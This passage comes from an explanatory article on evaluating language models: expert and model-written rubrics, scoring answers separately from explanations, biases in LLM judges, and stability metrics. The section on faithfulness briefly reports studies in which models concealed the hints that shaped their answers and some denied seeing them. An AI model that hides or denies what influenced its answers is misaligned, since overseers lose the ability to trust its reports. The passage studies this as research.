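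Experts wrote this rubric, but it still has the faults described above. Advising transfer accounts for almost half the positive points, and a response that fails to advise it also loses points. One criterion gives 7 points for suggesting light pressure, among other things, in a prolonged labour, and another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so a single sentence could meet both.

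The benchmark's overall score is the average across all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero. The criteria are tagged by dimension, so each dimension can also be scored separately. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, perhaps partly because the many criteria on completeness favour long replies. Physicians with access to the April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone.

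HealthBench scores depend on the judge and the sample of conversations as well as the rubric, so a score means little unless both are known. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 in the company's paper. When Inspect Evals ran o3 on 250 of the conversations in December 2025, with the older and cheaper GPT-4o mini as the judge, it scored 0.505, and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 0.502. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 in the paper, but it scored 0.205 on a sample of 250 in February 2026, again with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

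HealthBench was still in use in June 2026, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on it and on a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that physicians tried to make models fail in about a third of the newer benchmark's examples. The best system they tested, GPT-5.4 in a product for clinicians, scored higher than physicians who worked in their own specialty with web access and no time limit.

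Dhole used HealthBench to compare general and specific rubrics. Qwen models acted as judges and had to score a physician's response above a bad one. They were given no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria specific to the question. The specific rubrics gave the best results, and the shared criteria also did better than no rubric. With broader criteria, judges often passed both responses, which produced ties.

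However, the test was easy for specific rubrics. Dhole created the bad responses by asking a model to satisfy criteria taken at random from other questions. Such a response will usually fail specific criteria, such as those about childbirth at a rural clinic. The experiment did not test the harder task of distinguishing between two relevant responses of similar quality.

### Rubrics written by language models

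Few projects can employ 262 physicians for a year, so researchers have had models write the criteria instead. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the method that Shen and colleagues published in February 2026, automates much of the repair work described above. It has six steps:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first list of yes-or-no criteria.
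2. A judge model marks each sample response on each criterion.
3. If more than two of the eight responses pass a criterion, it is too broad. The language model then writes exactly two narrower ones.
4. Filters discard a criterion if it favours responses from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o), if it contradicts another criterion, or if another criterion already covers at least 70% of its meaning.
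5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the filters have discarded 15 proposals.
6. The remaining criteria receive weights that reduce the influence of those that tend to give the same verdict.

Taken literally, the paper's pseudocode splits a criterion only when all the sample responses pass it, whereas the text gives the threshold as more than two responses.

Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the worse of two responses. In the simplest case, with *m* equally good criteria of equal weight,

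P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

Here μ is how far each criterion's verdicts lean towards the better response, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. Suppose μ = 0.3 and σ = 1. If the errors are independent, going from 10 to 40 criteria lowers the limit from 0.64 to 0.17. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the same increase lowers it only from 0.85 to 0.82, which is the reason for removing overlapping criteria. The formula also assumes that every criterion tends to favour the better response, which is why there is a filter that compares a weak and a strong model. That filter can go wrong where people prefer a short or cautious response, and the researchers recommend switching it off or adjusting it in such areas.

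The tests of RRD used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and the other subtly wrong, and about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which GPT-4o, as the judge, chose the correct or preferred response.

| Rubric given to the judge | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
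| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD with adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A rubric written from the question alone was less accurate than chance on JudgeBench, possibly because its criteria were so broad that both responses often got the same total, which counted as an error. RRD depends on good sample responses. Its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3% when the researchers replaced Gemini's samples with ones from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

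Splitting criteria can go too far. In one of the paper's examples, a user requests a sales email for a service that speeds up websites, as short as possible and focused on the money it makes for customers. The first list has seven sensible criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical detail. RRD expands the list to 30 criteria, which include an analogy, case studies, statistics, and an outline of the process and the technologies used. An email that met them all could hardly be short. The new list has no word limit, although one criterion still requires concise language, and the overlap filter failed to remove one of two nearly identical criteria about search rankings.

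In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues start from pairs of responses in which one is already marked as preferred, and ask a model which criteria would explain the choice. In one pair, the task is to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". From this pair the model derives a *hard rule*, which the prompt states explicitly (use the negative form), and *principles*, which the prompt leaves implicit (keep the meaning and structure of the sentence). The model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if it leads to the original choice.

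The surviving rubrics served as training data for two models, one that writes rubrics and one that applies them. The pair, both built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1% on a set of preference-judgement tests, against 61.7% for the best earlier judge of similar size. Some of that gain may come from the newer base model, although untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 57.7% when asked to write and apply its own rubrics. The filter also deletes any rubric that exposes a voter's mistake, because such a rubric contradicts the original choice.

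In RubricRAG (Dhole, March 2026), a search program finds 20 HealthBench questions similar to a new health question, and a language model (Qwen3-14B) is given the physicians' rubrics for them before it writes its own. Dhole then scored the same responses with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics for the new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model had no examples, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples and 0.545 with similar ones. Retrieval also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, but increased the share of pairs of criteria that overlapped from 12.6% to 17.0%.

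A correlation of 0.545 is too low for these rubrics to replace the physicians' own. Some errors are basic. For the question about labour, the model given no examples assigned −5 points to "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a judge who applies this literally will deduct points for good advice. Errors like this may help explain why such rubrics gave an average score slightly below zero, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

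*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method meant to fill the gaps that a single author leaves in a rubric. A model writes criteria five times, as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. In one example, the request is to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single generic evaluator gives points for listing all the companies, while the combined rubric gives points for saying that the request is impractical and proposing a narrower one.

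Across three benchmarks and five judge models, the five roles beat the best competing method by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points. Fu and colleagues also ran the generic evaluator five times and pooled its criteria, to check whether the gain came only from having more criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the pooled criteria reached 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.1% for the five roles. This supports their claim that different viewpoints matter, though 55.1% is only slightly better than chance.

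Shen and colleagues' RRD removes overlapping criteria because they count the same quality twice. In the five-role method, Fu and colleagues delete only exact duplicates because they take agreement between roles as a sign that a criterion matters. Their argument would be stronger if the roles were different people. One model plays all five, so agreement may only reflect that model's tendency to produce the same criteria.

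### Can experts list what they value?

All these methods assume that a person or a model can put quality into words. The education researcher Royce Sadler disputed this in a 2009 critique of grading with preset criteria. A teacher may find an essay mediocre even though it meets every criterion, or excellent even though it falls short on several. The teacher may also notice a strength that the rubric doesn't list. Adding it helps with that essay, but the next one may have a different unlisted strength, and a list that covered every case would be too long to use. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument for comparing legal briefs.

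A common argument is that a rubric need not be complete in advance, because its writer can revise it after seeing outputs. The results for RRD give this some support. Seeing sample responses before writing the rubric raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.9% to 66.8%, and Llama 3.1 405B's from 41.5% to 56.0%. OpenAI revises its health criteria in a similar way, by turning physicians' comments on example responses into new rubrics. The physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses by June 2026.

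This addresses the complaint about foresight better than Sadler's other complaint, that the whole can differ from the sum of its parts. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o agreed with voters on 67.1% of pairs without a rubric and 64.7% with a rubric written after seeing responses, so the listed criteria captured slightly less of what voters wanted than the judge's overall impression did. With RRD, agreement rose to 73.7%. But Chatbot Arena's voters are mostly not experts, so the result is weak evidence about tacit professional skill.

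Revising a rubric based on a few outputs may fit its criteria to the quirks of those outputs. Scores from before and after a revision are not comparable unless someone scores the old outputs again. An evaluator can also ask judges for an overall verdict alongside the criterion scores and examine the cases where the two differ. If experienced lawyers prefer a brief that meets half the criteria to one that meets them all, asking them why may reveal a missing criterion.

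## Scoring the answer and the explanation separately

Many of the questions people give to language models have an answer key, unlike a task such as writing a legal brief. For these questions, an evaluator can check the final answer against the key without asking a judge to rate it, and use the rubric only for the explanation.

### Final-answer scoring

The evaluator prompts the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box on the last line. A program extracts the text there and compares it with a reference answer, ideally treating equivalent forms like 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

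Scoring answers with a program costs almost nothing, and two evaluators who run the same program on the same responses will get the same result. The program also gives no advantage to fluent or flattering responses.

People can still dispute the answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 questions correctly would have scored about 84%. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles an engineer assumes. The key is based on 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that used it would score zero on that question.

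Extraction can also fail when a response reaches the length limit before the model has written anything in the box, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. These responses score zero, even if the working is good.

The main weakness is that a match doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Multiple-choice questions make this worse. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes three ways models chose the right option despite faulty reasoning. Some guessed first and reasoned afterwards. Some made a small calculation error but were still close enough to pick the right number. Others got a result that matched none of the listed numbers and chose "something else", which happened to be correct. This last pattern made up about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs on multiple-choice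 questions. Yeadon and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their study to reduce lucky guesses.

### The four combinations

An answer can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be sound or unsound. This table shows all four combinations, using invented responses to a problem from Xie and colleagues' training set. If x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, what is xy + 1/(xy)? The quick solution is to multiply the two equations, which gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10.

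| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Multiplies the equations correctly and answers 10 | Multiplies 3 by 4, subtracts 2 "because there are two unknowns", and answers 10 |
| Wrong answer | Works out 10 correctly, then types 12 in the box | Forgets the 2 when multiplying out, and answers 12 |

To see how common each combination is, Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small model released in 2025, and had an LLM judge mark every step, though their counts add up to only 997.

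| | All steps correct | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the right answers came with a faulty step, and final-answer scoring gives them the same mark as the rest. It also gives no credit for partial progress. In the 591 solutions with both a wrong answer and a faulty step, the judge marked 1,521 of 3,151 steps as correct. That figure overstates the progress, because the judge had to assume, when marking each step, that all earlier ones were right, so a correct deduction from a false result counted as a correct step.

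So few wrong answers have sound explanations because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. When a proof looks sound but the answer is marked wrong, either the model miscopied its result, the program extracted the wrong text, the answer key is mistaken, or the judge missed an error. An evaluator can therefore pick out these cases to check by hand. When a question depends on incomplete evidence, however, good reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. For example, a doctor may reason well from a patient's symptoms to the most likely diagnosis and still be wrong.

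### What makes an explanation good

"Sound" covers several qualities, which a rubric can score separately. The table applies them to the question of whether a hospital's higher death rate shows that it gives worse care than a clinic.

| Quality | What the judge has to decide | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True premises | Are the stated facts true? | "Clinics admit sicker patients than hospitals do." |
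| Valid steps | Does each claim follow from the ones before it? | "The hospital's patients are sicker, so its care must be better." |
| Completeness | Do the stated reasons suffice for the conclusion? | "The two groups of patients are different." |
| Relevance | Does the material bear on the conclusion? | A paragraph on when the hospital opened |
| Clarity | Can the intended reader follow it? | Statistical terms with no definitions |
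| Faithfulness | Did these reasons lead the model to its answer? | The model recalled the answer from its training data and composed the reasons afterwards. |

Validity and completeness are hard to separate. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), the model QwQ-32B had to derive conclusions from a list of facts and rules. It inferred "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step as invalid, but LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. The judges were wrong by the standards of formal logic, but people often leave out obvious premises in everyday argument, and a reader who fills them in is not making a mistake. A rubric should therefore specify how much the explanation may leave unstated.

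Researchers differ on what counts as an error in an explanation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count a solution as unsound if it has a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues count only false claims, so a plausible statement without proof is not an error. They are stricter about abandoned attempts. A model may drop an approach without penalty, but any false claim it made along the way still counts as an error.

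Whether an explanation is complete can depend on the reader. A prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and gives "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3" as an example of incomplete reasoning. The researchers comment that one would also have to rule out divisibility by 5. But every non-prime number between 1 and 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the explanation is enough for anyone who knows that fact.

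One way to check validity is to mark every step and accept the explanation only if all of them pass. Guo and colleagues' ParaStepVerifier does this by splitting a solution into steps and having a language model check, with the whole solution as context, whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. In mid-2025, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for identifying flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. However, sound solutions are more likely to be wrongly rejected the more steps they have. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third, of sound solutions with 20 steps.

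Clarity and coherence may no longer be worth scoring for strong models. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators rated the coherence of solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the same rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the researchers dropped the question.

### Testing faithfulness

A judge can assess the first five qualities by reading the explanation and checking its facts against reference material. Faithfulness, however, concerns what caused the answer, which a judge cannot determine from the text alone.

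Some rubrics do include a criterion with this name. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) asked raters to judge whether an explanation reflected the message it discussed, without invented content. A reader can check that, but it tests accuracy about the input, so "grounding" would be a less confusing name.

To find out what caused an answer, researchers change something and see whether the answer changes. The most common method is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, then answers them again with a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option on 50 questions, the hint probably influenced those answers. If only 10 of the 50 explanations mention the hint, the model disclosed its influence 20% of the time. Some answers would have changed without the hint, because a model can answer the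 same question differently each time, so a careful experimenter also asks the original questions twice.

Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the main ones:

- Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. If the answer is the same, the missing steps were not needed to reach it.
- Insert a mistake into a step. If the model continues to the same answer, it may not have been relying on that step.
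- Paraphrase the reasoning. If the answer changes, something other than the meaning of the words was affecting it.
- Train the model to forget what a step states, then ask the question again. If the answer survives, the model probably did not need that knowledge.

These results can be hard to interpret. If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model might not have used that reasoning, or it might have corrected the mistake. Late steps often repeat or check a result the model has already reached, so removing them would not change the answer even if the explanation were entirely faithful.

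Published scores vary widely. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, whereas Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and put their faithfulness at 39.7% to 89.9%. The training method predicted a model's score better than its size did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hint in the question even though the hint had demonstrably changed their answers.

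Such a wide range suggests that faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion and found that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. It also cites a comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were much more faithful than similar models without a reasoning stage, but the comparison used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. All these figures come from models released before March 2026, so they are at best a rough guide to the models in use at the end of that year.

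Final-answer scores can't replace these tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. A model that copied the hint would get about 75% of the answers right without doing arithmetic. To detect this, the researchers recorded whether the model mentioned the hint and how it performed when the hint was wrong.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a valid proof, whether or not it records how the model found the result. A hospital that wants to predict how a model will handle the next patient needs an explanation that shows what actually influenced the model's last answer.

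### Evidence that the two scores differ

The comparison is clearest in mathematics, because the same solution can receive one score for its final answer and another for its proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives a rubric for olympiad proofs with four possible scores. A complete and rigorous solution earns 7 points, and a sound solution with minor errors earns 6. Substantial progress listed in the problem's guidelines earns 1. Everything else earns 0, including a correct final answer that rests on a fundamentally flawed argument. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) follows the same principle with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and its instructions to the judge, GPT-5.5, say that a solution must both give the answer and prove it.

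A proof grader usually also needs a reference solution, but may then penalise proofs that use a different method. The prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to accept only the reference answer but to allow different methods of reaching it.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in June 2025, using 146 competition problems with definite answers. They collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both now superseded. Graduate students with experience of mathematical competitions assessed the reasoning, and three different experts reviewed each assessment in turn.

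| Source of problems | Problems | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models scored 80.1% on final answers and 39.7% on reasoning. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 right answers had a sound argument behind it. Common faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples and assuming the conclusion while trying to prove it. Guessing from examples works well when only the final number counts, because the pattern in the first few cases often continues.

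Yeadon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in September 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, compared with 50% in Guo and colleagues' study. The newer models are probably better at reasoning, but we can't tell from these figures how much better, because the studies covered different subjects and Guo and colleagues also counted gaps in reasoning as faults. Some of the 24 might have earned full marks under the olympiad rubric, which ignores failed attempts that the model later discards.

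The explanation score is also less certain than the answer score. Physicists labelled 174 of these solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 after debating them. For solutions with both sets of labels, the labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both sets marked a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time.

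Outside mathematics, Ochieng and colleagues found that a model could score very well on its answers and badly on its explanations. In August 2025 they tested seven models on WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and the local slang, Sheng. Each model labelled a message as positive, negative or neutral and explained why. Mistral-7B and GPT-4-32k tied for the best average F1 score, 0.90, on 6,121 messages whose label two Kenyan annotators had agreed on. But Mistral-7B came last when two annotators rated a sample of explanations on four yes-or-no criteria (grounding, awareness of context, coherence, and clarity and completeness). GPT-4, used as a judge, also ranked it last, although it generally gave higher ratings than the human annotators did.

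The prompt asked for the explanation before the label, so Mistral-7B wrote poor explanations and then chose the right label anyway. This suggests that the label did not depend much on the explanation. However, the two rankings are based on different sets of messages. Only 180 of the 480 explanations were for messages with an agreed label. The rest were for ambiguous messages or ones that GPT-4 had rewritten to reverse their sentiment.

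In Ochieng and colleagues' experiment, the quality of a model's explanations did not predict how well it coped with rewritten messages, although they argue that weak explanations go with fragile performance. Mistral-7B's score, adjusted for messages it failed to label, fell from 0.89 to 0.47 on the rewritten messages. Nearly all of that fall came from missing labels, as the model returned a valid label for only 47.6% of the messages but had an F1 score of 0.98 on those. Gemma-3-27B, whose explanations had earned high ratings, also fell to 0.47 for the same reason.

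### Can models recognise a right answer with a wrong reason?

LLM judges that score explanations need to recognise bad reasons for right answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this in June 2026. They asked a model to answer a question correctly but justify the answer wrongly, without signalling that the justification was wrong. The prompt included an example response to "What is 2 + 2?", which gave the answer 4 but explained that adding two and two gives five after carrying a unit. In a separate call, the same model had to decide whether the generated response gave the correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

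The scores below are averages for the ten models, adjusted for chance so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement between what the model had to write and what it later recognised.

| Type of response | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | −0.08 |

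With two possible verdicts, a score of 0.58 means the models recognised 79% of the wrong reasons they had been told to write. They did better when the answer was also wrong. They did no better than chance on incomplete reasons, which is less surprising given how debatable the prompt's example is.

Individual models differed widely on right answers with wrong reasons. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.90, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05. These scores do not reliably rank the models as judges, because a low score could mean either that the model failed to spot a wrong reason or that it never wrote one. The correct verdict was "yes" in every case, so a model that agreed with everything would score 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A better test of judges would use explanations that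 experts had already labelled, with equal numbers of sound and unsound ones.

### Why the scores still correlate

Xie and colleagues report a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They gave an LLM judge 100 solutions produced during training and a rubric for each problem, with 664 criteria in all. Solutions with the right answer completed 74.2% of the reasoning steps listed in the rubrics and made 2.5% of the listed mistakes. Solutions with the wrong answer completed 24.7% of the steps and made 24.2% of the mistakes. The correlation between completing the listed steps and having the right answer was 0.62.

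Part of this correlation comes from how the rubrics were made. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, and a program sorted the solutions into right and wrong. GPT-5, which also had the correct answer, then wrote criteria that captured the difference between the two groups. Criteria chosen because they separate right from wrong solutions will correlate with correctness. Some criteria also contain the answer. For the algebra problem above, one reasoning step is to isolate xy + 1/(xy) and state that it equals 10.

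The two scores should correlate, because good reasoning is the most reliable way to get a right answer. An explanation score unrelated to correctness would be suspect. In practice, how often the scores disagree matters more, and the rate can be high even when the correlation is strong. In Xie and colleagues' sample of 997 solutions, the correlation between having the right answer and having no faulty step is 0.56, yet half the right answers contained a faulty step. Most of the correlation comes from the 591 solutions that had both a wrong answer and a faulty step. An evaluator who judged explanations by the final answer would be right about nearly all the solutions with wrong answers but only half of those with right answers.

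### Judges who know the answer

An LLM judge may ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the result is correct, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among the known biases of LLM judges as "fallacy oversight". ProofGrader, a proof-grading system built on OpenAI's o3 model and described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), had related weaknesses. It sometimes gave too much credit to proofs whose layout mirrored the rubric, even when their central claim was false. It also treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. But it was not lenient overall, since it marked 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

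The most direct evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues. Eight judge models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, classified each of the 237 physics solutions as containing an error or not. The first prompt contained only the question and the solution. The second added the correct answer and an explicit warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. With the answer, the judges' average accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. This measure gives equal weight to catching errors and passing sound solutions, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

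The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the judges caught many more errors. When the answer was right but a step was false, they caught no more than before, and possibly fewer, so the improvement doesn't show that they got better at checking reasoning. In a further experiment, the researchers left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the judges a false "correct answer".

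| Solutions | What the judges were shown | Change in the share they flagged as containing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The true answer, instead of none | +30 points |
| Right answer, false step | The true answer, instead of none | −8 points (95% interval: −20 to +3) |
| Wrong answer | The solution's own wrong answer, instead of the true one | −66 points |
| Right answer, no error | A wrong answer, instead of the true one | +58 points |

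Judges flagged a wrong solution 39 percentage points less often when they were given its own wrong answer than when they were given no answer. When they were given a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, they reported errors that did not exist. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, where a reader would take it for a real finding. The judges were to a large extent comparing conclusions and reporting the result as a verdict on the argument.

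The result for right answers with a false step matters most for explanation scores, but it is also the least certain, because there were only 24 such solutions and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Swapping the answers gave stronger evidence, because the reasoning was identical in both conditions and all seven judges' scores moved in the same direction.

Other misleading information has similar effects. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that an earlier score left in the prompt influenced a judge's new score, and that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked the computer system and confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but still failed the work because of a false note that an expert had found a problem. The judge scored the work 0.70 with the note and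 0.99 without it.

The explanation can also affect how a judge scores the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges such as Qwen3-8B accepted more answers once they could read the reasoning, and on school mathematics problems some accepted nearly all answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that, on questions about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion. Asking for both scores in a single call can therefore cause errors in either one.

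### Hiding the answer, or holding it constant

The simplest remedy is to give the two tasks to different judges. A program or a judge with the answer key scores the final answer without seeing the explanation. Another judge scores the explanation without the key, and preferably with the final answer removed.

Judges in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment were much more accurate with the key, but the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers, which final-answer scoring already identifies with almost no effort. The key added little to the explanation score except a bias, so withholding it loses little useful information. Yeadon and colleagues also had the judge commit to a verdict before seeing the correct answer, then allowed it to revise. An evaluator who keeps both verdicts can see how much the answer changed the verdict.

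Hiding the key from the judge works less well on easy questions, because a capable judge will solve them itself. Judging is also difficult without the key, and the judge's accuracy in that case was only moderately better than chance.

Human graders need the same precaution. The graduate students who graded for Guo and colleagues had the reference solutions and the results of the automatic answer check, and Xie and colleagues' step judge had the correct answer. If knowing that an answer was right made these graders more lenient, the true share of right answers with faulty reasoning is higher than the half that both studies report.

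Another approach is to compare explanations that support the same answer, so that a judge can't prefer one for its conclusion. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine, logic and the interpretation of stories. Four small models each answered every question three times. A program split the 12 responses to each question into steps, merged the steps that meant the same thing, and assembled the explanation whose steps had the most support across the responses. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared this explanation with a randomly chosen one for the same answer. It assessed whether each explanation was grounded in the question, whether its steps were sound and whether it had gaps, without being told whether the answer was correct.

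After adjustment for length, the judge preferred the best-supported explanation with a probability of 0.61 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.64). The probability was highest for medical questions, at 0.69. For graduate-level science it was 0.56, with an interval that included 0.5.

Both explanations led to the same answer, so the answer's correctness can't account for this preference. But the experiment did not establish that the preferred explanations were sounder, since no expert checked them and several models can share the same misconception. A preferred explanation could also be bad, just better than the alternative. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and for those questions the judge was choosing between two arguments for a false conclusion.

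## Scoring stability when the question is reworded or asked again

An evaluator can score an answer and its explanation from a single response, but stability describes how a model behaves over a set of related questions. An ordinary preference vote doesn't measure stability, because the voter sees only one response from each model and would vote the same way whether a model always gives that answer or gives it half the time.

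### Repeating, rewording and changing the question

An evaluator can send a model the same question several times. The answers may differ because models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. The evaluator can also edit the question. The answer should stay the same if the edit only changes the wording, but it should change if the edit alters a fact that matters.

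Changing a fact in the question can expose a mistake that rewording it cannot. In the hospital example, model B answered "no" to all five rewordings and model A to only four, so B had the better stability score. If the question also said that the hospital's patients were no sicker than the clinic's, the higher death rate would be much stronger evidence of worse care, and a good answer would acknowledge this. Model A based its "no" on the hospital's patients being sicker, so the added fact would remove the basis for its answer. Model B based its "no" on the hospital having more patients, which would still be true, so it would probably answer "no" again.

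### RQEval's formulas

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, describe how RQEval scores six dimensions of reasoning. Its consistency score covers repeated questions. The model answers each question three times at a temperature of 0.7, and

consistency = (1/N) Σ mᵢ / (K(K − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of questions, K is the number of responses to each, and mᵢ is the number of pairs of responses to question i that give the same final answer. Three responses make three pairs, so a question scores 1 if all the answers match, 1/3 if only two match and 0 if all differ.

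This formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. High accuracy guarantees some consistency, but 40% accuracy does not. If a model gets 90% of questions right on every run, any two runs must both be right on at least 80% of them, so their answers match on those questions.

The robustness score covers rewording:

robustness = (1/|C|) Σ rᵢ / P

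C is the set of questions the model answered correctly in their original wording, P is the number of rewordings (three), and rᵢ is how many rewordings of question i the model also answered correctly. If a model gets 60% of questions right and has a robustness of 0.9, it will on average answer both the original and a given rewording correctly for 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the questions. The share it gets right in all four versions could be anywhere from 42%, if every failure falls on a different question, to 54%, if the failures all fall on the same questions.

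RQEval's software makes the three rewordings in fixed ways. It replaces one word with a close synonym, changes the order of clauses, and translates the question into French and back. Two annotators checked whether a sample of the rewordings kept the original meaning. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.91, but kappa doesn't measure how many rewordings passed.

If the software can't produce a new version, the model gets a zero for that rewording, even though the model made no error. Robustness scores also reflect ordinary randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time regardless of wording, its expected robustness on that question is still only 0.8. An evaluator can correct for this by also measuring how often the model repeats a correct answer when asked the original question again.

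### Results for seven models

Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need common sense) and a set they wrote themselves. Newer models had replaced most of the seven by the time the paper was revised in August 2026.

| Model | Correctness | Consistency | Robustness | Efficiency | Local coherence | Similarity of responses |
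|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
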